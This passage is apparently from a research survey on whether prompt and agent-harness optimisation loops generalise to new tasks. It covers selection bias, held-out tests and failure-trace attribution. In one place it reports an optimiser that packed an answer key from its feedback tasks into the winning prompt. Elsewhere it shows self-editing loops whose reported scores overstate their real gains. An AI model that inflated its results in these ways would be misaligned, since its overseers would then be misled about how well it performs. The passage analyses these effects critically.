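*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) applied GEPA to an agent that searches a document collection and writes reports with citations. The agent ran on GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than those in Hu and Tang's experiments. Its score runs from 0 to 1 and measures citation quality, with zero for a wrong answer. The score rose by 0.202 on 24 selection tasks and by 0.079 on 500 held-out tasks about other topics.

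The gain was overstated by 0.123 because, on the selection tasks, the winning prompt scored 0.093 higher than on the held-out tasks and the original prompt scored 0.030 lower. The original prompt's low score was ordinary chance variation with 24 tasks. Two further runs reported gains of 0.290 and 0.147, when the real gains were 0.130 and 0.112. Every run produced a real improvement, but the overstatement varied almost fivefold between runs that differed only in their random seed. The overstatement in one run is therefore a poor guide to how much to subtract from the gain reported in the next.

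*SPLICE* (2026) contains a starker example from another prompt optimiser, tested on SST-5, a five-point sentiment classification task. In one arm of an experiment, the selected prompt scored 59.9% on the validation set and the original scored 54.0%. On the test set, the selected prompt scored 56.3% and the original 56.2%. Nearly all of the six-point validation gain was therefore error, and more than a third of that error arose because the original prompt scored lower on the validation set than on the test set.

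*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) reported a smaller gap. Its tool used GPT-5 to rewrite prompts for two smaller OpenAI models on five benchmarks, in at most three rounds. The 17 edited prompts it returned gained an average of 7.9 points on the validation tasks and 5.2 on the test tasks. Twelve improved on validation, but three of those did worse on the test tasks. Each of the three lost only one test task, so chance could explain all three declines.

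Hu and Tang's results would suggest a larger gap with only 14 to 32 validation tasks per run. The gap may be smaller because the tool did so little selecting. It never had more than three candidates, and in eight of the 17 cases it returned the last prompt it wrote instead of the one with the best score. However, the editor was also given results from the validation tasks, which should make the validation scores more optimistic.

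Mitra and Mahmud also recorded which individual answers changed. One edited prompt gained 12 points on 25 validation questions. On a test of 49 questions about hearsay in US law, it repaired eight answers and broke nine, a net loss of one answer, or 2 points. By the formula √(v/n), the typical error of a comparison with 17 discordant tasks out of 49 is about 8 points. Some of the 17 changes had nothing to do with the edit, because the models also changed some answers when the researchers reran an unchanged prompt.

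### How much can a prompt memorise?

Picking a lucky winner can inflate a score, and so can an editor that copies answers from its feedback into the prompt. Lumer and colleagues found that nearly half the words in the winning prompt belonged to an answer key, which listed questions from the feedback tasks, their answers and the addresses of the sources.

This key did not cause the gap, because the selection tasks covered different topics and it had no answers to them. It did not help much even with the feedback questions it contained, where the winning prompt beat the original by 0.090, about as much as on unfamiliar topics. With the key removed, the prompt scored 0.036 lower on 100 held-out tasks, a difference that could be chance. Lumer's team attributes the gap to selection on a small set with a noisy judge.

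Memorised answers can raise scores in other settings. When Mitra and Mahmud deliberately gave the editor the test examples as feedback, accuracy reached 95.3%, compared with 73.4% without them. The research agent may have benefited less because it already answered about 92% of the feedback questions correctly and most of its score depended on citations.

A short prompt has little room for either kind of overfitting. It cannot hold an answer key, and there are few short, natural prompts for a given task, so a search among them has fewer chances to find one that fits the examples by luck. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, make this precise with a generalisation bound, an upper limit on the error a prompt will make on new data. Before looking at the examples, one gives every possible prompt h a probability P(h), for instance the probability that a language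 model would write it. In the standard form of the bound, with m examples and confidence 1 − δ,

true error ≤ measured error + √[(−ln P(h) + ln(m/δ)) / 2m].

The gap between a prompt's reported and real gains can be larger when the prompt is less probable. The limit on each prompt's gap can hold for all prompts at once, so it remains valid however long the search runs and however often it reuses the examples.

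Madras and colleagues tested this on one task, recognising hate speech. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a log-probability of −17.4. Because probabilities add up to at most one, no more than about 37 million prompts can be that probable. A 30-word prompt that the search had optimised for accuracy had a log-probability of −83.3, which raises the limit to about 10³⁶ prompts. With 160 examples and 90% confidence, the formula gives a maximum gap of 28 points for the short prompt and 53 for the long one. The actual gaps were much smaller, but the long prompt's was still the larger. Its error rate rose from 8.7% on the examples to 14.1% on new data, while the short prompt's fell from 13.1% to 11.2%.

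These bounds are still very loose. The best one guaranteed an error rate below 46.8% for a prompt that got 11.2% wrong. An earlier paper, *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023), used far more data, and its bounds for image classification often came within a few points of the real error.

The theory is compatible with the large gaps in Hu and Tang's runs. With 16 examples, the formula allows a gap of 84 points even for a prompt as short as "Is this hate speech?". Optimised prompts are rarely that short, and two that GEPA produced in those experiments had 755 and 2,151 words.

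### A loop with almost no gap

Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, describes a prompt-rewriting loop whose result held up on new data. Murin used three differently worded prompts to extract the same facts from hospital discharge summaries, such as whether the patient was at risk of falling. There were no human labels to check against, so Murin measured agreement between the prompts' answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A larger model then rewrote one of the prompts where its answers repeatedly differed from those of the other two. In two rounds, the targeted disagreements fell from 547 to 75.

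The median kappa was 0.70 on the 150 summaries used for refinement and also 0.70 on 150 others that Murin had set aside. On a later sample of 5,000 it was 0.65. The design explains much of this stability. The loop accepted any rewrite that preserved the required output format, whatever its score, so it did not select prompts that scored well by chance, and it ran for only two rounds. The median may hide some overfitting because it covers many fields and all pairs of prompts, while the loop changed a single prompt on certain fields. Three prompts can also give the same wrong answer, so stable agreement is not evidence of stable accuracy.

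### An inflated score can still pick a good prompt

Research on hyperparameter search separates two problems. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* uses "meta-overfitting" to mean essentially that scores are inflated, and "overtuning" to mean that the search replaced an earlier best candidate with one that does worse on new data. If every candidate's score is ten points too high, there is a lot of meta-overfitting but no overtuning, because the candidates are still ranked correctly.

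In that study's reanalysis of large public collections of tuning runs, about 60% of runs showed no overtuning. In about 70%, the search lost less than a tenth of the best improvement it had found during the run. In about 10%, it ended with a worse configuration than it started with. More data and repeated cross-validation, which averages the score over many splits, made overtuning rarer and milder. Longer searches made it more likely, but this effect levelled off.

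These rates probably don't apply to prompts. They exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved test performance, and several of Hu and Tang's Banking77 and GSM8K settings would be among them. The part of the reanalysis that varied the amount of data used at least 500 examples, so even a single 20% split left at least 100 for validation, far more than the 16 to 30 in many of the prompt searches above. Most of the tuning runs also drew their settings at random or from a grid, whereas a prompt editor reads about failures and starts from a prompt that won an earlier round.

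A large gap between the reported and real gains does not always mean that the search chose a poor prompt. When GEPA used 16 tasks on TREC, the gap was very large, but the prompt was about as good as the one it found with 256. MIPROv2, also on TREC, had a much smaller gap but lost half of the available gain by choosing on 16 tasks. In Hu and Tang's pre-registered greedy loops, 13 of the 69 changes accepted on 16 tasks lowered held-out accuracy by 1.8 points or more, compared with 17 of the 150 accepted on 256 tasks.

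Scores on a small set of examples carry some information about which prompt is better. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), an optimiser chose prompts using small samples of validation data, and its choices beat the average candidate on unseen data by a median of 1.7 points. The rank correlation between the small-sample scores and the scores on unseen data was weak, with a median of 0.20, and it was not positive in 13 of 34 cases. A small set can also fail to show a large difference. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compares two sequences of edits to prompts that check whether a source supports a claim. Both got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their scores on 120 held-out examples differed by 8.3 points.

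Occasionally the chosen prompt is much worse than the original. In *MAGE* (2026), prompts that GEPA optimised with 30 training examples scored 34.0%, while the original prompt scored 62.4%. The test had only 50 questions, but a fall of 28 points is too large for the small sample to explain. *MAGE* attributes the fall to overfitting, although a prompt that broke the answer format could have the same effect.

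Even an accurate held-out score measures performance only on tasks like those in the held-out set. *TextReg* (2026) points out that a prompt can do well on new examples from the same source and still get worse at harder or slightly different tasks.

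## Do improvements to an agent's code and tools carry over to new tasks?

Rewriting a prompt changes what the model reads, while rewriting a harness can also give the agent a new tool, make it back up files before a risky command, or stop it from finishing without an answer. These changes ought to help with tasks the editor has never seen. Many published gains don't show whether they do, because the final measurement used the same tasks as the search, as with Meta-Harness on Terminal-Bench 2.

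In experiments that used unseen tasks, gains carried over well when the original harness lacked something the tasks required, but the average gain was small or zero when it already had the essentials. A loop that adapts the harness to a single task and keeps working on that task can do very well, but this doesn't show that the changes would help on new tasks.

### Four ways to use five attempts

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether editing a harness helps more than letting the agent try again. The experiments ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revision of the command-line benchmark that repairs 28 of its 89 tasks. Each method started from the same plain harness, whose only tool ran shell commands, and had five attempts per task.

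- **Parallel sampling** makes five independent attempts with the unedited harness and picks one.
- **Sequential refinement** also leaves the harness alone, but the agent reads a summary of its previous attempt before trying again.
- **Harness evolution** is a self-editing loop. The agent attempts every task once per round, and an editor then revises one harness that all the tasks share.
- **Harness scaling** gives each task its own harness, which the editor revises after every attempt at that task.

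For harness evolution, Wang's team ran the loop from *Agentic Harness Engineering*. They switched off the component that looks up harnesses other people have tuned for the benchmark, so any gain had to come from feedback.

They ran the comparison with and without access to each task's unit tests, the automatic checks that decide whether a solution is correct. Without the tests, the model chose the best of its five parallel attempts, and the other methods used their latest attempt or harness. With the tests, the agent or editor was told which attempts had passed, and the test results also determined the final answer or harness. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the three models.

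| Method | Without unit tests | With unit tests | With unit tests, solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without unit tests, harness evolution did no better than leaving the harness unchanged. With GPT-5.4, the score fell from 75.3 to 69.7. Wang and colleagues attribute this to edits guided only by the agent's own judgement. The drop equals five tasks, and each score is an average of two runs. The unedited harness with GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4 in one set of runs and 56.9 in another, so differences of two or three points mean little here.

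With unit tests, the gap between harness evolution's 69.7 and parallel sampling's 82.0 overstates how much worse harness evolution did. The 69.7 is the success rate of a single attempt, while parallel sampling gets credit for a task if any of its five attempts passes. If harness evolution also gets credit for a success in any of its five rounds, it reaches 79.0. Five attempts with successive versions of the harness therefore solved slightly fewer tasks than five attempts with the original, which gives no sign that the edits let the agent solve tasks it couldn't solve before.

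The comparison leaves out that parallel sampling needs several attempts at every future task, whereas an engineer has to improve the harness only once. Even a modest improvement could be worth more than repeated attempts, provided that it carries over to new tasks.

### How repeated attempts can look like a better harness

Suppose an agent solves a certain task half the time, and the editor makes a useless change after each of the first four rounds. The agent has a 47% chance of failing in the first round and passing in at least one of the next four. When this happens, the log shows a failure, then an edit, then a success, so the edit looks like the cause.

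This effect is large on Terminal-Bench. With the unedited harness, the models solved 67.6% of tasks in one attempt and 82.0% in at least one of five, so repetition alone raised the score by 14 points.

A loop that reports its highest-scoring round also benefits from chance, though less. Suppose five identical harnesses each run the same 89 tasks, of which 20 are coin flips and the rest always have the same result. The score then has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, and the best of the five rounds is on average about 2.9 points above the true pass rate. Harness evolution's measured gain with unit tests was 2.1 points, so edits with no effect could appear to produce as much progress.

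Measuring the final harness on held-out tasks removes both effects.

### The same loop on unseen tasks

Wang and colleagues then split the 89 tasks into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for the final test. The average test score was 63.2 both before and after harness evolution. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With two runs of 34 tasks, one attempt changes the score by about 1.5 points, so the gain and the loss each amount to about one attempt. Doubling the number of rounds for Claude Opus 4.6 did not help.

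Harness evolution gained 2.1 points when the search and the measurement used the same tasks, and zero on the test tasks. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of severe overfitting, but their results support a weaker conclusion. The first gain was so small that little could be lost on new tasks, and the difference between the two could be chance.

Overfitting also doesn't fully explain the reported edits. The most specific edits came from harness scaling, where the editor recorded which version of a program to install or how a particular dataset stored its text. Harness evolution mostly added general rules, such as producing a first result early and copying fragile files before changing them. When written advice stopped helping, the editor added code that shortened long tool outputs or prevented the agent from finishing without a result. These habits are sensible, but they didn't raise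 the score.

One explanation from Wang's team is that a shell and a basic prompt are already enough for most of the tasks these models can solve, and the remaining failures come from the model's reasoning. The small selection set may also have contributed. With 10 tasks, one success changes the score by 10 points, and the typical error of a comparison is also 10 points (√(v/n) with v = 0.1). The editor may therefore have written a better harness that the loop did not select.

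*Agentic Harness Engineering* reports a more favourable result for the full system. Its finished harness had the highest overall success rate on a different benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which is evidence of transfer to new tasks. The harness also helped other families of models on Terminal-Bench 2, but those tasks were not new. The SWE-bench Verified result does not contradict Wang's experiment, which tested a reduced version of the system for only five rounds. In the original system, the useful changes were to tools, memory and the code around the model, not to the system prompt.

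### Adapting the harness to one game

Wang and colleagues found a much stronger case for harness editing in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The agent sees a grid of coloured cells and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score rewards completing levels in few actions. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit for that level. Later levels count for more.

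The agent used VISTA, a harness that supplies images of the game and tools for inspecting them, and could take up to 2,000 actions per game. In one version, the harness stayed fixed while the agent refined its play. In another, the agent could keep notes about the game, and in the last, it could also write its own tools, instructions and automatic rules during play.

| Model | Fixed harness | Editable notes | Editable notes, tools, instructions and rules |
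|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

With Claude Opus 4.8, the fully editable harness beat the fixed one in 19 of the 25 games and did worse in four. Most of the editing went into tools. The two models wrote about 11 and 20 tools per game and ran each about ten times.

In one game, tools removed an obstacle that notes did not. GPT-5.6 Terra had to match small symbols, but it misjudged their size and could not compare them reliably by eye. With notes alone, it spent 1,320 actions trying combinations on the second level and never solved it. With the fully editable harness, it wrote programs that extracted each symbol's exact pixels and compared symbols under rotation and reflection. It finished all six levels in 256 actions.

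These results show adaptation to one task. The agent edited its harness while playing a game, and its score came from that same game. In the symbol game it wrote 17 different tools, roughly one for each level's layout, and several had a level number in their names. Wang's team did not test whether a harness from one game helps in another.

The feedback was also much better than in the Terminal-Bench experiment. The game shows the result of every action and makes it clear when a level is complete. If the agent misunderstands a rule, its next moves will often reveal the mistake. A harness that must work across many terminal tasks gets only one pass-or-fail result per task in each round, and a single pass may be luck.

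A second test used EdgeBench, where agents spent 12 hours writing and improving programs that play complex computer games. Editing the harness raised the average score on five games from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. Scores with editing were slightly lower in three of the ten comparisons. For both methods, the reported score was the highest of the whole run, so luck could have raised either figure.

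### From five games to twenty others

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) tested transfer on the same 25 ARC-AGI-3 games. A model built a complete harness from a nearly empty repository and used it to play five development games. It then read the records of those games and revised the code, played the five games again, and revised the code again. The other 20 games were the held-out set.

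They tested seven models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, and ran the process three times for each of the nine combinations. That produced 27 independent lineages of three versions each. Every version played all 25 games, for a total of 2,025 evaluations.

After two revisions, the average score rose by 8.42 points on the development games and 2.80 on the held-out games. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the revisions may have had a useful average benefit or none. Fifteen lineages improved and 12 got worse. The development gain overstated the held-out gain by 5.62 points (interval 1.78 to 9.77).

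A likely cause of this overstatement is that the models fitted their revisions to the games whose records they had read. The winner's curse cannot explain it, because the experiment did not select versions by their scores and counted the second revision whether or not it had helped. The two sets of games also began with similar scores, 26.1 and 24.5. The size of the effect is uncertain, because leaving one development game out of the calculation reduces the overstatement to 3.0 points.

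Some large changes did carry over, although the average does not show them. In one lineage with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model detected that three development games had hit the harness's own limit of 100 decisions. It raised the limit, improved the harness's memory and added information about objects and animations. This second revision raised the held-out score from 29.2 to 53.6 at nearly the same cost. In another Sol lineage, the revisions replaced a continuous record of the game with separate calls and a short notebook. The cost per game fell from $31.39 to $7.18, but the held-out score also fell, from 44.0 to 22.0. Both lineages changed several things at once, so the results do not show which edit was responsible.

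Lehmann and Vahdati ran one finished harness ten times on the 20 held-out games to measure how much scores vary by chance. The scores ranged from 43.4 to 55.4, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. They also repeated the comparison between the first and last versions for three lineages. One large gain and one large loss reappeared in all three repetitions, but the repetitions did not settle whether a change of about two points was real. This variation is far too small to explain the 34-point gain that Wang and colleagues found when Claude Opus 4.8 adapted its harness to each game.

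All 54 revisions changed at least 84 lines of code, although the models were allowed to leave the harness unchanged. Lehmann and Vahdati calculated what would have happened if each lineage had used whichever version scored highest on the development games. This rule keeps the original harness in nine lineages, reduces held-out losses from 12 to five and raises the average gain to 4.53 points (interval 0.81 to 8.68). They devised it after seeing the held-out results, so it still needs a fresh test. Some systems already include a check of this kind. The one in *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, accepts edits only after regression testing.

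The harnesses still had much room to improve, despite the small average gain. With Claude Opus 5 at the same reasoning effort, a harness developed under human direction scores 100 on every public game, whereas the twice-revised harnesses averaged 40 on the held-out games. The comparison is not equal, because the developers of the human-directed harness had used all 25 games to choose between designs. Two revisions may also be too few. Lehmann and Vahdati mention RRSI, a system that limits its edits, with reported gains on held-out tasks after 20 to 40 rounds.

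### When the original harness lacks a tool

In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found large gains on unseen tasks. Nine models each edited a harness for a tenth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The editors could test their changes on 160 validation tasks (the selection set), and Huang's team then measured each final harness on 448 other tasks. The overall score started at 29.7, and the editors raised it by 6.2 to 16.6 points.

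Nearly all of this came from one kind of task:

| Kind of task | Original score | Change across the nine editors |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 11.7 | +12.5 to +34.8 |
| Office work | 38.4 | −0.6 to +3.3 |
| General agent tasks | 48.4 | 0.0 to +11.0 |

The original harness could run shell commands and submit an answer, but it had no dedicated tool for searching the web. The most successful editor, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote one, along with a program that removes clutter from web pages. A search tool helps with almost any search question, so it doesn't matter much which questions prompted the editor to write it. Office tasks needed more specialised procedures, and the editors achieved little on them. Terminal-Bench may have given such different results because the original harness already had a shell, which is most of what an agent needs there.

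Evo-Bench probably shows larger gains than an ordinary collection of tasks would. Huang's team first ran 2,329 tasks with 12 different harnesses and discarded those on which better harnesses did not tend to score higher. From the rest, they favoured the tasks on which better harnesses raised scores the most. This makes sense for comparing editors, but it leaves out many tasks on which a better harness would make no difference.

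Even here, some validation scores overstate performance on held-out tasks. Huang and colleagues report the best validation score so far, averaged over the whole run. For Qwen3.7-Max this average was 49.3, so the highest validation score was at least that, but the final harness scored 41.5 on the held-out tasks. Huang and colleagues suggest that editors find good designs early and then damage them. Lucky or overfitted validation scores would produce the same pattern, and the two explanations are hard to separate with one run per editor. Lehmann and Vahdati cite a similar finding from another benchmark, HarnessOpt-Bench, where the best validation score during a search is usually higher than the chosen harness's test score.

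An agent's overall score can also rise while its score on one type of task falls sharply. When GLM-5.2 did the tasks and Qwen3.7-Max edited its harness, the overall score rose from 38.0 to 42.7, but the score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9.

### Moving to a different benchmark

A different benchmark is a harder test of a finished harness than held-out tasks from the original benchmark. *TransHarness* (2026) found that a harness that improves performance on the original tasks can reduce it on another benchmark.

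*Harmony Harness* (2026) reports a test in which Meta-Harness developed a harness on each of two benchmarks for writing secure code, BaxBench and SecRepoBench, and then ran it on the other. Both transferred harnesses scored lower than the unedited one: 39.3 compared with 42.9 on BaxBench, and 36.7 compared with 46.7 on SecRepoBench.

The paper's own method stores general changes separately from those meant for one benchmark and loads only the general ones elsewhere. Its imported harnesses scored 57.1 on BaxBench and 70.0 on SecRepoBench. This suggests that a harness can contain both useful general changes and harmful specific ones, and that a loop can separate them if it labels each change when making it. But the evidence comes from the method's own developers, and the test sets seem to have been small. All the scores would fit sets of 28 tasks for BaxBench and 30 for SecRepoBench. If those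 were the sizes, Meta-Harness lost one task on BaxBench and three on SecRepoBench, while the new method gained four and seven.

### What small test sets can detect

Agent tasks take far longer to run than classification questions, so researchers often test on only a few dozen. If v is again 0.1, the typical error in comparing two harnesses on 34 tasks is about 5.4 points. An effect must be about 2.8 times the typical error, or 15 points here, for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Wang and colleagues reduced the error by averaging over two runs and three models, but all the runs used the same 34 tasks. Their average of zero is good evidence against a large general improvement, but little evidence for or against an improvement of three points, which would still be valuable to someone who runs the agent every day.

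Small sets make positive findings unreliable in the same way. A harness that solves two more tasks out of 30 gains almost seven points, and developers are more likely to publish that result than a loss of two tasks. *HarnessCompass* (2026) divided SWE-bench Verified better, with 50 tasks for the search and 450 for the final test. With 450 tasks, the typical error falls to about 1.5 points, and the experiment can usually detect a gain of four points.

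Testing a harness on more tasks measures that harness more precisely, but it cannot show whether the loop would produce an equally good one if it ran again. In Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment, three lineages with the same model and settings ended with changes of +33, −15 and −11 points. Lineages differed so much that, with 27 of them, only an average gain of about 6.5 points or more could be reliably detected. They estimate that detecting a gain of three points would take 126 lineages and cost about $85,000.

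## Do records of failure tell the system what to change?

A failure trace can help an editor repair the failure it records, but that repair doesn't reliably improve the system. In controlled experiments, small models that saw a failed question often repaired it but broke several others. In the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), showing the editor a particular failure had no detectable effect on which failures its edit repaired. Traces have helped most when many failures shared a cause that the editor could change.

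### From a trace to an edit

Each step between a failure and an edit can lose or distort information. The system first records the run, and even a complete record may not show that anything went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied customer-service agents that often gave up early and politely handed the customer to a human. Successful runs can end with the same handoff message, because success depends on the final state of the database. A Mistral model that judged the transcripts called 99% of the runs failures, although about 10% had succeeded. Its confidence in each verdict separated successes from failures no better than chance.

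A trace may also be too long to use whole. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) excluded 23% of its software-repair traces when testing GPT-5.4 because they exceeded the model's input limit. Many systems therefore shorten or summarise traces, and any clue lost in the process is missing from every later step.

Next, a model has to diagnose the cause. In an example from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), one agent retrieves a film ranking at step 12, another overlooks a film in it at step 16, and step 19 gives a count of five instead of six. The mistake to correct is at step 16, three steps before the wrong count appears. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses the term "downstream contamination" for later steps that look worse than the mistake they inherited.

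Finally, the editor turns the diagnosis into a change, and a plausible diagnosis can lead to a harmful change. *Harness-R1* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Gemini 3.5 Flash edited the harness of an agent that does household tasks in a text-based simulation. The new code inferred which stage of the task the agent had reached and forced the matching action. On tasks with two objects, it made the agent put the first object in place before collecting the second. The number of tasks the agent solved in that batch of ten fell from seven to zero.

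### How often do models find the step that caused a failure?

Researchers have mostly measured the diagnosis step. The 2025 benchmark Who&When contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Annotators marked the decisive error in each run, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best automated method at the time identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the step where the decisive error occurred in only 14.2%.

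Models from 2026 do little better when they read the whole log at once. Deng and colleagues tested three of them alongside their own method, DeFA, which maps how each step uses the results of earlier ones and then traces how errors spread. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each approach named the right step.

| Model | Whole log, exact step | Whole log, within three steps | DeFA, exact step |
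|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9 | 68.5 | 52.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.7 | 72.8 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 15.8 | 60.9 | 50.0 |

A more careful procedure roughly triples accuracy, but long runs remain difficult. On runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA with GLM-5.2 found the decisive step only 17.2% of the time. In *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna examined logs one step at a time and was right in 16 to 32% of cases, depending on the set of runs.

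*TRAIL* (2025) sets a harder task, because a model must locate and classify all 841 errors in its 148 traces. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on research tasks and 5% on software repair. When Madvil and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, GPT-5.4 scored 14.6% and 1.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower.

The same GPT-5.4 reached 61.6% and 63.8% when it judged each model call and tool call separately, in a framework built by Madvil's employer, the evaluation company Deepchecks. These percentages are the share of reported errors that match an annotated one, so missed errors don't lower them. Still, much of the difficulty seems to come from reading a whole trace at once, which is how many editors receive their feedback.

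### What the attribution scores leave out

Some of the low scores may be too pessimistic. In the table, models that miss the exact step often name one nearby, which may be enough for an editor that reads the surrounding steps anyway. In a ten-step run, however, a margin of three steps on either side covers much of the log. *AgentAtlas* (2026) suggests that part of the gap arises because some models name the step where the error becomes visible, whereas annotators name the decision that caused it. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that many failures have several reasonable explanations, which would mean that models score poorly mainly because benchmarks accept only one.

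Other scores are too high. *Who&When Pro* is a much larger benchmark of 12,326 failures, each of which its developers made by replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error. Given the whole log, the three models in the table found the error in about 70% of a sample of its text runs. But injected errors can be recognised without understanding the run. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-counting classifier that was given one step's reasoning at a time, so it could not check a step against the rest of the run. It still found 95 to 100% of the errors in two of the benchmark's agent systems.

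On another benchmark, which mixes injected errors with mistakes that agents made on their own, a similar classifier found 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. A method that does well on injected errors may therefore be of little use to a self-editing system, whose failures are natural.

For many failures, no single step is to blame. To find the decisive step, Naagarajan and Streif replayed each failed run and checked, after every change the agent made to the database, whether the correct actions could still complete the task. In only 66 of 596 failures did a step make that impossible. In the rest, the agent had stopped too soon. Researchers often label the last step in such cases, and on these data, always choosing the last step without reading the run was right 67 to 96% of the time.

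There is some evidence that better diagnoses lead to better edits. Deng and colleagues took Trace2Skill, a system that turns traces into reusable written instructions, and replaced its analysis of failed runs with DeFA. Accuracy on 100 new spreadsheet tasks rose by 6 to 15 points in each of four settings. DeFA changed the whole analysis, so the gain may not come from locating the right step.

### A fair test of whether the failure shaped the edit

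When a system reads a failure trace, edits itself and scores higher, it may have used the trace to identify what to fix, or the edit may be one that would have helped no matter what the system had read. Rong He uses three measures to distinguish these possibilities.

The billing assistant answers 200 questions and gets 40 wrong, ten of them about refunds. The editor sees one of the wrong refund answers. Its edit corrects that answer, four of the other nine wrong refund answers and three of the 30 wrong answers on other topics, but it also makes 12 correct answers wrong.

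- **Directedness** is the repair rate of the failure shown minus the repair rate of the other failures. Here it is 1 − 7/39, or 82 percentage points. A single edit gives a very noisy value, so the measure is an average over many edits.
- **Category-level spread** is the repair rate of the other failures in the same category minus the rate in other categories. Here it is 4/9 − 3/30, or 34 points.
- **Net score change** is the familiar measured gain, taken over all the questions. Here it is (8 − 12)/200, or −2 points.

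The edit is strongly directed and helps with related questions, but it makes the assistant worse overall. A loop that uses only scores detects only the overall decline.

Directedness is a fair test only if the system draws the failure at random. If the editor could choose, it might pick an easy one, and a high repair rate would then reflect that choice. With a random draw, the failure shown to the editor is on average as hard to repair as the others, so if its content doesn't influence the edit, it is no more likely than they are to be repaired. The idea comes from a 1943 experiment in which Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether bacteria mutate in response to a threat or regardless of it.

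Zero directedness doesn't mean that an edit is useless. Imagine that an agent's failures have m equally common causes, all within the editor's reach. The editor identifies the cause of the failure it sees with probability a, and otherwise repairs one of the causes at random. A repair fixes each failure with that cause with probability s. In this special case of He's explanatory model, the expected directedness is

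a · s · (1 − 1/m).

With five causes and a perfect editor, directedness is 80 points. With one cause, it is zero because the edit repairs every failure equally, even though no edit could be more useful. Directedness also approaches zero when most failures have causes that no configuration change can fix, such as a weakness in the model's reasoning.

### What DGM's edits repaired

DGM picks its failed tasks at random, and its developers published the logs, so He could apply the test to six runs. The runs cover two coding benchmarks and three versions of the system: the normal one, one where the original agent makes every edit, and one without an archive. In 145 cases, an edit prompted by a failed task produced a working agent that later attempted the same task.

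The edits repaired the failure they were shown 8.3% of the time and the parent's other failures 11.6% of the time, a difference of −3.3 points (95% interval −8.2 to +2.0). They repaired 12 of the failures they were shown, compared with 16.4 expected if being shown a failure made no difference. The test had an 89% chance of detecting an 8-point advantage for the failure shown, so a large effect is unlikely, but a small one is possible. The edits also did not favour other failures in the same programming language or code repository as the one shown.

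This may be because different failures can lead to the same proposal. Early in one run, three failures from two repositories all led to a proposal to let the agent change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. The overlap is partly intended, since DGM is designed to produce general proposals. Even so, as He argues, an edit that removes the cause of one failure should fix that failure more often than a randomly chosen other one, unless all the failures share that cause. The failures also seem to have been a poor guide to what was worth changing. Edits based on them raised the score by an average of 0.33 points, compared with 0.34 for edits based on general goals written by DGM's designers.

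DGM's best score rose from 20% to 50%, even though a typical edit in the main run fixed about seven of the 58 tasks it was tested on and broke about six. The average change was +1.1 points, with a standard error of about the same size. The effects of individual edits varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 6.4 points after subtracting estimated evaluation noise. Selection among edits that vary this much can raise the best score even if the average edit achieves nothing.

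A simulation confirmed that this could be enough. Each edit's true effect was drawn at random from a distribution with a mean of zero and the measured spread, and the simulation followed DGM's rules for choosing parents and keeping agents. Each version ran 2,000 times.

| DGM version on SWE-bench | Highest score observed | Median in simulation | Middle 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.37–0.65 |
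| Original agent makes every edit | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.31–0.59 |
| No archive | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23–0.27 |

The simulation shows that selection among edits with no average benefit is enough to produce DGM's rise, but not that this is what happened. Its inputs come from the runs it reproduces, so the close match is not an independent prediction, and a small positive average effect would fit as well. It also takes the spread of edit quality as given. If reading about failures led the editor to try bolder or more varied changes, failure feedback contributed in a way that directedness does not measure.

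The version without an archive gives more direct evidence that selection matters. In that version, every working agent replaced its parent regardless of score, and the best score in 80 rounds was only 23.3%.

### Repairing the question and breaking the rest

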